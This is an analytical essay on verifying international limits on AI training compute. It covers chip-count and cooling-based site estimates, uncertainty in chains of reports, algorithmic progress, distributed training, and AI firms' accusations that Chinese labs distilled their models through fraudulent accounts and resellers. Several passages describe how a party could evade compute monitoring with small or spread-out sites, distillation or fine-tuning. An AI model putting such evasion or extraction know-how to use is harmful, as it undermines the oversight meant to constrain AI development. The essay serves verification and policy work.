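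If DeepSeek's figure is right, Epoch AI's estimate was 3.4 times too high, even though its analyst had DeepSeek's technical papers and expert knowledge of such models. One case isn't enough to calibrate a method, but it suggests that a factor of 4 is optimistic for a building about which nobody has published anything. Epoch AI labels an estimate in its database "confident" if the 90% range is a factor of 3 either way, "likely" if it is a factor of 10, and "speculative" if it is a factor of 31. Widening the range from a factor of 4 to a factor of 10 raises the estimated chance that the flagged building exceeded the limit from 19% to 30%, because the central estimate is below the limit.

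### One run and a company's whole stock of chips

In January 2025 the public argument about DeepSeek moved from the size of its run to the number of chips it owned.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek, December 2024 | chips in the cluster that trained V3 |
| 50,000 H100s | Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI, January 2025 | chips the company had |
| about 50,000 "Hopper" chips | the research firm SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | chips DeepSeek could use, of several types |
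| about 20,000 "H-series" equivalents | DeepSeek's founder, May 2026 | the company's computing at that date |

Wang, an American executive whose company sold services to DeepSeek's competitors, made the remark on CNBC. TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO* attributed it to DeepSeek's own CEO, so a reader of that article would have mistaken an outsider's allegation for an admission by the company.

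The SemiAnalysis figure counts something different from Wang's, so it does not confirm his. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that 50,000 Hoppers, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, are "not the same as 50,000 H100". They believed that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with many more H20s on order. The H20 is a weakened chip for the Chinese market, worth about 0.15 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's conversion. If the other 30,000 Hoppers were all H20s, DeepSeek had about 24,500 H100-equivalents, roughly half of 50,000. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives the SemiAnalysis total as about 60,000 because it includes 10,000 older A100s that High-Flyer bought before the export restrictions.

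The founder's figure comes from a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine and dated the meeting to May 2026. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang Wenfeng put the company's computing at about 20,000 H-series equivalents, most of it delivered in the previous two months. DeepSeek would then have had fewer than 10,000 at the start of that spring, which is hard to reconcile with its having 24,500 over a year earlier. High-Flyer's chips may explain part of the gap, since SemiAnalysis counted what the two firms shared. Liang may also have understated the figure, because he was asking investors for money to buy chips and, as a Chinese founder, had little reason to disclose any that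 might have evaded American controls.

The type of chip is also in dispute. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed delivering the H800s for R1 before the restrictions took effect, while American officials suspected that DeepSeek also held H100s without authorisation. For newer models, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes numerical traces in published models, including DeepSeek's, that match Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The traces show which hardware created a model's starting values, which suggests but doesn't prove that the same hardware trained it. They don't reveal how many chips were used, and a covert project would presumably not publish a model for analysts to examine.

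None of these totals contradicts the 2.788 million hours. A company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them while the rest serve customers, run experiments or, in High-Flyer's case, trade shares. Much of the coverage missed this, including TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*, which treated the company's spending on hardware as if it disproved the reported cost of the run. Patel and colleagues estimated the spending on servers at $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the reported training cost. But the $1.6 billion is the price of buying machines for every purpose over several years, while the training cost is the notional rent on some of them for under two months.

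DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and experiments. It was a mistake to compare that figure with the total budgets of American companies, and Allen called the comparison unfair in his *Written Testimony* to a House committee. He said the figure also left out later fine-tuning, although DeepSeek's table includes $10,000 for fine-tuning V3. The separate accusations that DeepSeek copied American models concern where its data came from and would not change the count of operations.

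An analyst judging compliance needs both numbers. The stock of chips limits how large a run the company could have carried out. 24,500 H100-equivalents could have completed a run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 12 times the size of V3, on the same schedule and at the same efficiency as V3. If an agreement banned runs above 10^25 FLOP, the stock would be reason enough to ask for the company's records, but only a run above that limit would be a violation.

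### From cooling fans to computing power

Estimates of a hidden site's stock often begin with a photograph of its roof. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and measures their fans. From the specifications of several hundred products, it has worked out how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. Then it calculates

computing power in MW = heat removed per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

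The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the electrical power used for computing by the power per chip, which includes each chip's share of the power for other equipment. When it doesn't know the chip type, it infers it from the owner's recent purchases.

The product specifications imply that real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI's other checks found closer matches. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, it estimated 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Where it had another figure to compare against, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure, and it expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same comparison figures, so the comparisons are likely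 to overstate its accuracy. A fair test would use sites left out of the adjustment.

The factor of 2 also holds only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI first looked at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. It caught the error because that was far too much for a building of that size. An agency might miss the same error at a secret site, where a large estimate might match what people already feared. Analysts could also underestimate some Amazon data centres, which hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

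Counting fans also gives an estimate of how much power a site could use rather than how much it is using. If the 20 MW in the example case came from a fan count alone, the true capacity could be anywhere from 10 to 40 MW, and how the building uses that capacity would be a further uncertainty.

### How China's computing became 6,000 times larger

Mistakes about units can be much bigger than mistakes about fans. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint of an April article from the South China Morning Post, compared the 1,882 exaflops of AI computing reported by China's industry ministry with the combined speed of the Chinese machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. An exaflop here is 10^18 operations a second. The ministry's figure was more than 6,000 times larger, and the article reported that some experts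 saw signs of a "dark pool" of computing.

The two figures use different number formats. The Top500 measures speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an earlier official Chinese total explicitly in 16-bit numbers, which chips handle far faster. The South China Morning Post article explained the difference further down and put the adjusted total at 120 to 230 exaflops. The Top500 ranking is also incomplete, because China has stopped submitting its best machines. China's own list of 100 supercomputers added up to 1.406 exaflops in 2024, according to *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* (Tom's Hardware).

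| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Official AI total against Chinese machines on the Top500 | 6,000 |
| The same, with both in 64-bit terms | 380 to 730 |
| The same, against China's own list of 100 | 85 to 160 |

The remaining gap exists because the supercomputer ranking was never a count of AI data centres and omits most of the world's AI chips.

The official total is more useful when converted into H100-equivalents. If each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, 1,882 exaflops is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, fewer than the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's researchers had estimated from outside. The Chinese government discloses the total. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 exaflops) for the end of 2025, and ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*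 (2026) reports 2,185 exaflops for the end of June 2026.

The claim became less accurate when it was repeated. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* put the Top500 at roughly 300 exaflops worldwide and the Chinese figure at six times that. The fastest machine on the list runs at about 1.8 exaflops, so a total of 300 would take more than 160 machines of that speed. The writer probably turned China's 0.3 exaflops into 300 and then mistook it for the world total.

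Errors like this one appear in reputable sources. One version of Georgetown University's translation of CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* gives China's computing power as 135 exabytes, a unit of storage, while another correctly uses exaflops. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) records an AI-written sentence that gave V3's training time as "2,788M" hours instead of 2.788M, a thousand times too long. At that figure, training on 2,048 chips would have taken 155 years. An AI checker caught the mistake but wrongly asserted that DeepSeek's paper gives no training cost.

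Checking reported figures against each other often reveals an error. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* reports that R1 trained on 648 chips for about 198 hours and then for another 80. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $360,000. With 512 chips, the cost would be about $285,000, close to the published $294,000, so "648" is probably a garbled "64×8".

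### How an estimate loses its range

Even when every number is right, the uncertainty tends to get left out as one report builds on another. Epoch AI announced its database of data centres in November 2025, promising "surprisingly narrow margins", but gave the factor of 2 uncertainty only on the methodology page. A year later, Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used its cooling units to estimate its power at 286 MW, and from that estimated that about 113,000 chips were already running, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. In their subtitle, they put the site at "roughly 7%" of the computing of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even if the Colossus 2 figure were exact, the range would be 3 to 12%.

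Anyone who quotes the subtitle passes on a single number. The next analyst treats it as an input with no error, adds a range only for the new step, and reaches a conclusion that looks more certain than any of the steps behind it. This does the most damage when the result depends heavily on one assumption. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate starts from about 558,000 H100-equivalents, the minimum China would need if its chips were always available for work. It reaches 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet is 20% utilised, a figure based on conversations and on the range others propose. At 40%, the estimate would be 1.4 million, so the close match with the supply-side count is less reassuring than it first appears. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found published estimates of China's data-centre capacity that differ by a factor of 15.

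In the example case, the result is a range from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26. A summary could fairly describe this as "about half the limit", which a minister might read as a finding of compliance, or as "up to twice the limit", which sounds like an accusation.

Cautious officials can distort the estimate further. If the specialists on chip numbers, chip speed and utilisation each pass on only the top of their range, to be safe, the product is 4.3 × 10^26. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of a run that large is about 1 in 250, but the leadership would receive the figure as a reasonable upper estimate. Each report should instead give its central figure, its range and the assumptions it shares with earlier reports, so that the next analyst can recompute the total.

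### Counting chip-hours from inside

Inspectors who can enter the data centre don't need to guess at utilisation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which the operator records what its chips did and inspectors check parts of the record. The operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The flagged building had about 33 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its chips are H100s using 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 28 million chip-hours even at the full rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The operator could then clear the building by proving that about 5.5 million chip-hours, a sixth of the total, went to other work. If the inspectors can't rule out 8-bit numbers, which double the rated speed, the run needs only 14 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to account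 for more than 19 million.

A party may still have exceeded the limit after analysts clear one building, because developers can spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Two buildings like the flagged one, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, would reach 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A third site with 5,000 chips would take the run over the limit, and that site, at 6.5 MW, would be smaller than any that satellites are known to find reliably.

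## Keeping a judgment current while AI changes

The estimate of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the 20 MW building won't change much with time, because it describes 90 days that are already over. But every year developers find ways to do the same with less compute, so they can get more out of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators who set a limit of 10^26 FLOP presumably worry about what a model trained with that much compute can do. A report that judged a site correctly can therefore mislead its readers two years later.

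### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Better training data probably accounts for much of it, despite the name. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when the parties signed takes, two years later,

10^26 / 3² = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation needs about 32,000 H100s, whose servers draw 42 MW. Two years later, 3,600 chips drawing less than 5 MW would give the same capability, and satellites are not known to reliably find sites that small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that monitors have to cover more and more hardware to keep detecting the same capability.

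The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study, and most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one capability scale. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability, since the models within a family share the same methods and data. It attributes the remaining improvement to better methods, which gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. Depending on the family, though, the estimate could be anywhere from no improvement to fiftyfold.

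*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. It tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach each level of capability, which fits the case of a violator trying to copy something that already exists. However, the result depends on subjective weights.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that no single rate of algorithmic progress applies to training runs of every size, because some innovations help large runs far more than small ones. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho converts the paper's results into a rate of 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so that figure is a long extrapolation. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Published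 estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Needed after two years, starting from 10^26 | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2 × 10^25 | 10 months |
| 3-fold | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8 months |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5 months |
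| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^24 | 4 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2 months |

The calculations below use the threefold rate, which is near the cautious end of this table.

### The price of using a model is a different number

The price of getting answers from a finished model has also fallen quickly, which is easy to mistake for a gain in training efficiency. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* cites a September 2026 study which found that the cost of a fixed level of performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

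Customers pay less when chips get cheaper or suppliers compete harder, but neither reduces the FLOP in a training run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove both effects. It estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year and attributes only about threefold to better algorithms, and that threefold is for running models rather than training them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates running from training in principle, but has so little data on running models that the final estimate, about 2.5-fold a year, combines one figure for running models with three for training them.

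An analyst who applied the 13-fold price trend to training would conclude that the capability needs only 6 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. That is one-nineteenth of the figure the threefold rate gives, and at that level many ordinary server rooms would look suspicious.

### Gaining capability without a large new run

Developers also improve models through post-training, which follows the main training run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. An analyst who used training compute to rank the two models' capabilities would have put them in the wrong order. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought as big an improvement on some tests as the Transformer, the design underlying modern language models.

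Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The small model's abilities are therefore hard to judge from its own training run, a point that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes about compute limits in general. Fine-tuning someone else's model also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of the original amount according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A party could thus adapt a foreign model trained with 10^26 FLOP using less than 10^24 FLOP of its own.

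Longer inference can also add capability without more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all existing legal thresholds count training compute, with no duties attached to inference. The agreement in the example case also attaches no duties to inference.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* instead treats a threshold as a useful first screen for models that deserve a closer look, which seems right for analysts too. A run above 10^26 FLOP is still a good reason to ask questions, but the absence of such a run is becoming weaker evidence that no further questions are needed.

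### When a training run has no single site

Most of the search methods in earlier sections assume that a large training run happens in one large building. But OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes.

Distributed training is difficult mainly because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a run like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years over ordinary home connections if the machines exchanged everything at every step. Newer methods let each site work alone for up to 500 steps and then send compressed updates. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the sites trained independently for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, so an analyst looking for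 constant heavy traffic between them would not have found it.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, about seven times the scale of the previous record. With a trillion training tokens, the standard formula gives 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/230 of the limit in the example case.

People disagree about how much distributed training matters for monitoring. In *Import AI 398* (February 2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that it breaks an assumption behind much AI policy, that governments can control AI development by watching large data centres. By contrast, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that multi-gigawatt sites are easy to track. Epoch AI found that training runs distributed over the internet were growing about 20-fold a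 year but still used a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, and it doubts that they will catch up this decade.

That forecast compares distributed runs with a moving frontier, but a treaty limit is fixed. If distributed runs grew 20-fold a year, they would go from 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 10^26 in under two years. That is a 230-fold increase, well within the 50- to 5,000-fold increase in training compute that Epoch AI thinks the networks could eventually support.

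A government would also have an easier time than a network of volunteers, because it could connect a handful of its own sites with fast cables. Spreading a training run over eight sites loses about a third of the useful compute, which a determined violator could accept. Low-communication training methods seem to work better as models get larger, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

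An estimate for the whole party therefore has to cover all the sites whose use nobody can explain, including those too small to matter on their own. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, but accepts that a competent adversary might get around the providers.

### Two opposite errors

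Suppose that, two years after signature, a party releases a model as good as those that took 10^26 FLOP to train when the agreement began. An analyst relying on the original assessment thinks that 90% of violators would have such a model by now, but only 5% of compliant parties. The likelihood ratio is then 18, which raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 67%. But the 5% is outdated, because a compliant party could have trained the model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and had nothing to declare. If 80% of compliant parties with good laboratories would have one, correcting that figure alone lowers the ratio to 1.1 and the probability of a violation to 11%.

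The same outdated assessment can also make a small site look harmless. If the 20 MW building spent its 90 days on one training run, the chance that the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP was 19%. An identical run two years after signature would still have a 19% chance of breaking the rule, but it would have a 96% chance of exceeding 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which by then would be enough to match the capability that worried the negotiators. An analyst could fairly tell a minister that the run was probably compliant, but the minister might well take this to mean that it was probably harmless.

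A 90-day run on only 1,000 H100s, which draw little more than 1 MW, could match that capability about three years after signature at the threefold rate, or after 18 months at the tenfold rate. Those dates may be too early, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found smaller gains in smaller runs. But small hardware is already useful. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

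Inspectors could reduce both errors by testing a laboratory's models for improvements that its declared work does not explain, a check that Scher lists. The check only works if inspectors know what permitted work can currently achieve.

### What American officials expected in 2025

China's progress in early 2025 surprised many people in Washington whose job was to follow it. Katrina Mulligan handles OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies. She said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model five months later (The Washington Times, 2025).

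So the forecast of the lead was about right. Mulligan says nobody at OpenAI expected that the first laboratory to catch up would be Chinese, and she called it a "jarring moment" for the company and the government. Her account is one company's recollection, and OpenAI benefits when officials take Chinese competition seriously. Still, it shows how forecasters can estimate timing well while being wrong about who is competing.

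Two other assumptions look weak in hindsight. The first was that a shortage of advanced chips would slow Chinese developers roughly in proportion to its size. Mike Kuiken, a member of the congressional commission that monitors China, told The Washington Times that nobody should be surprised when engineers under export controls look for workarounds. The second was that matching a reasoning model would take a huge new training run. DeepSeek said R1's reasoning training cost about 5% of what it reported for the base model, although outsiders dispute how much the company spent overall.

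Analysts could also overreact. Clark thought the response to DeepSeek was "a bit overhyped", because compute still mattered and he expected Western laboratories to pull ahead again with more of it. He thought competition was unusually strong whenever a technique was new, and noted that a second Chinese company, Moonshot, also had a reasoning model. An analyst would have been wrong to dismiss Chinese laboratories in December, and also wrong to decide in February that chips no longer mattered.

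### Anchoring and slow clearance

Anchoring is the tendency to start from an existing figure and adjust it too little. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. An agency's last assessment is a much more credible starting point than a number from a wheel, and an analyst who departs from it has to explain why colleagues were wrong.

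Slow clearance makes this worse. Suppose new evidence two years after signature puts the compute requirement at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The analyst is reluctant to move that far from the original 10^26 and settles on 3.3 × 10^25, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. Reviewers, lawyers and partner agencies then take nine months to clear the report. By then the requirement has fallen to 4.9 × 10^24, so the published figure, which the next analyst will start from, is already nearly seven times too high. Anchoring accounts for a factor of 3 and the delay for a factor of 2.3.

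Public reports have a similar lag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, cites a 2024 study's estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Ho published his guess of tenfold the same month. The ranges overlap, so the older figure isn't necessarily wrong, but a reader who planned around its midpoint would expect slower change than some specialists did.

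### Expiry dates and triggers for review

The simplest remedy is to give every assessment an expiry date, after which nobody may cite it without a fresh review. Analysts can use the halving times above to set the date. A conclusion that would change if the compute requirement halved should expire within eight months at the threefold rate and within four at the tenfold rate. A finding about who owns a building can last much longer.

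Reviews also have to be frequent enough to catch changes in how likely the agreement is to last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which both sides' computing keeps growing, which shortens the time each has to respond if the other cheats. In Gan's example, both countries have good reason to keep the agreement until about month 19. After that they may not, although neither has broken it. With these illustrative inputs, an agency that reviewed its assumptions only every two years would miss the change.

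Each assessment should also list the technical assumptions it depends on, with an event that would reopen each one. For the flagged building, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Event that triggers a review |
|---|---|
| The capability of concern took 10^26 FLOP at signature, and the requirement falls threefold a year | A developer reaches it with a tenth of the expected compute |
| A run this large needs one large site | Someone completes a distributed run above 10^25 FLOP |
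| Most capability comes from the main training run | A new post-training or inference method brings a large gain, or a strong model appears that others can distil |
| The building holds H100s running at 40% utilisation | A newer generation of chips reaches the party, legally or otherwise |

Someone has to be responsible for watching for these events, some of which will happen in secret. Barnett warns that governments may get no clear signal before they lose the ability to restrain AI, because nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. A fixed expiry date prompts a review of the judgment even if nobody noticed an event.

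An agency can update its own assessment, but all the parties must consent to a change in the agreement's limit. An analyst might be sure that a building like the flagged one holds an AI cluster, and give even odds that the cluster is being used for training. If the parties lowered the limit to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, that analyst would raise the probability of a violation from about 10% to about 48%, even though nothing inside the building had changed.

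Revisions like this cause political problems. A minister who hears in March that a site is probably compliant, and in September that it may well not be, could reasonably wonder whether the analysts are guessing or whether somebody pressured them. The other party will complain that the standard keeps changing. Officials who want a tougher line can also keep asking for reviews until one supports it.

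Announcing review dates and triggers at the start helps the agency, because a scheduled revision is harder to portray as a change of mind. With each revision, the agency should also state how much of the change comes from new evidence about the party and how much from technology or a new limit. For this building, all 38 percentage points would come from the new limit. A leader who has publicly called the other side compliant may still prefer the old assessment, and an agency that revises often will often have to defend the new one.

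## Using AI companies as sources on their rivals

AI companies will often be the first to notice events that should reopen an assessment, such as a foreign model that needed far less compute than expected. An agency will have to ask these companies what they know, although most of them stand to gain or lose money from the answer.

### What only the companies know

A developer that sells access to its models keeps logs of who used them, when and for what, which satellites cannot collect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. Chip makers know the first buyer of each shipment, and cloud providers know who rents their machines. Developers also employ many of the people who can judge whether a rival could have built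 a model with the chips it admits to having. But these employees base their judgment on their own methods, so they may wrongly suspect a rival with better methods of cheating.

Governments get much of this information on the companies' terms. Helen Toner runs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said that companies decide whether, when and in what form to share information about how fast AI is advancing. She was talking about the companies' own models, but they have the same freedom over information about competitors.

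| Kind of firm | What it can see | What it might gain from a finding of violation | What it might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | usage logs, typical training costs | restrictions on foreign rivals, an end to limits on its own training | foreign sales, new reporting duties |
| Chip makers | first buyers of chips | little, unless a competitor supplied the chips | export markets, freedom from tracking rules |
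| Cloud providers | customers, running time, power use | customers who leave a suspect rival | its own customers, penalties if it hosted the work |
| Firms that sell intelligence | satellite images, hacked networks, trade records | publicity and contracts | reputation, if the finding proves wrong |

A developer that dislikes an agreement has a particular reason to accuse a foreign party of violating it, because the accusation might end the agreement. Firms can mislead an analyst without lying, as when a security company checks a hundred networks and publishes only the three alarming results.

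### The distillation accusations

AI companies' biggest set of public accusations against their rivals concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The companies allege breaches of their terms of service, and no international agreement covers distillation. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, says it is uncertain whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. But the same companies would give agencies much the same kind of evidence about compliance with a real agreement.

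Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained it on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, says that xAI has made similar accusations against Chinese companies, citing xAI's risk-management framework of August 2025.

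In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and had developed new ways to hide what it was doing (Taipei Times (2026)). FDD reports that the memo described DeepSeek employees using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI also reported suspicious activity from other Chinese developers, some university laboratories and Russia, and asked the government to help industry set norms for defending against distillation. Google published its own threat report the same day, and Toner counts Google among the three American companies that reported distillation by Chinese firms.

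Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China, gave the most detailed account eleven days later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

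Anthropic published no logs, but it did publish one example prompt, which approximated those it had seen. It called for a joint response by industry, cloud providers and policymakers. It argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for chip export controls, which it already supported.

In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign, with more than 28 million exchanges (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Osmonbekov (2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*) connects the dispute to Anthropic's plan to go public. Investors would want to know whether a Chinese competitor could copy the product, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to seek the government's protection.

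By then the American government had taken up the accusations. In an April memo, the White House promised to work with AI companies to identify distillation campaigns and punish those responsible (Michigan Public (2026)). In July American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the claim (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

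On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted. About the Chinese state, they said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". An agreement that held governments responsible only for what they order would not cover campaigns they merely knew about.

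On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Johnson (2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*), OpenAI offered no hard evidence that people associated with Moonshot were responsible.

### How to read the counts

Anthropic published new figures in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them with the period each one covers, and dividing each figure by the number of days in its period changes how the figures rank.

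| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Although Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. A count taken over two weeks might also reflect an unusually busy period. An agency should ask for daily figures for the whole year before comparing two laboratories or saying that the practice is growing.

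The counts also don't measure how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Toner found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but said public information did not make clear how much it helped them. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Just Security also says the gain is hard to measure from outside. Yet the three agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. Usage logs can't establish that, because they don't cover the rival's training.

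Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, tries to fill the gap with a different argument. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the American frontier, and Mahmood thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag. But the lag could also result from Chinese labs learning from published research or consistently having fewer chips, so it is only weak evidence of distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi takes a position between the officials and their critics, saying that distillation from Claude was clearly part of how Moonshot built K3 but nowhere near all of it.

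### What the accused said

None of the three laboratories accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and none of the six named in September answered The Next Web. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company that trades with both countries has reasons to stay quiet even if it did nothing wrong.

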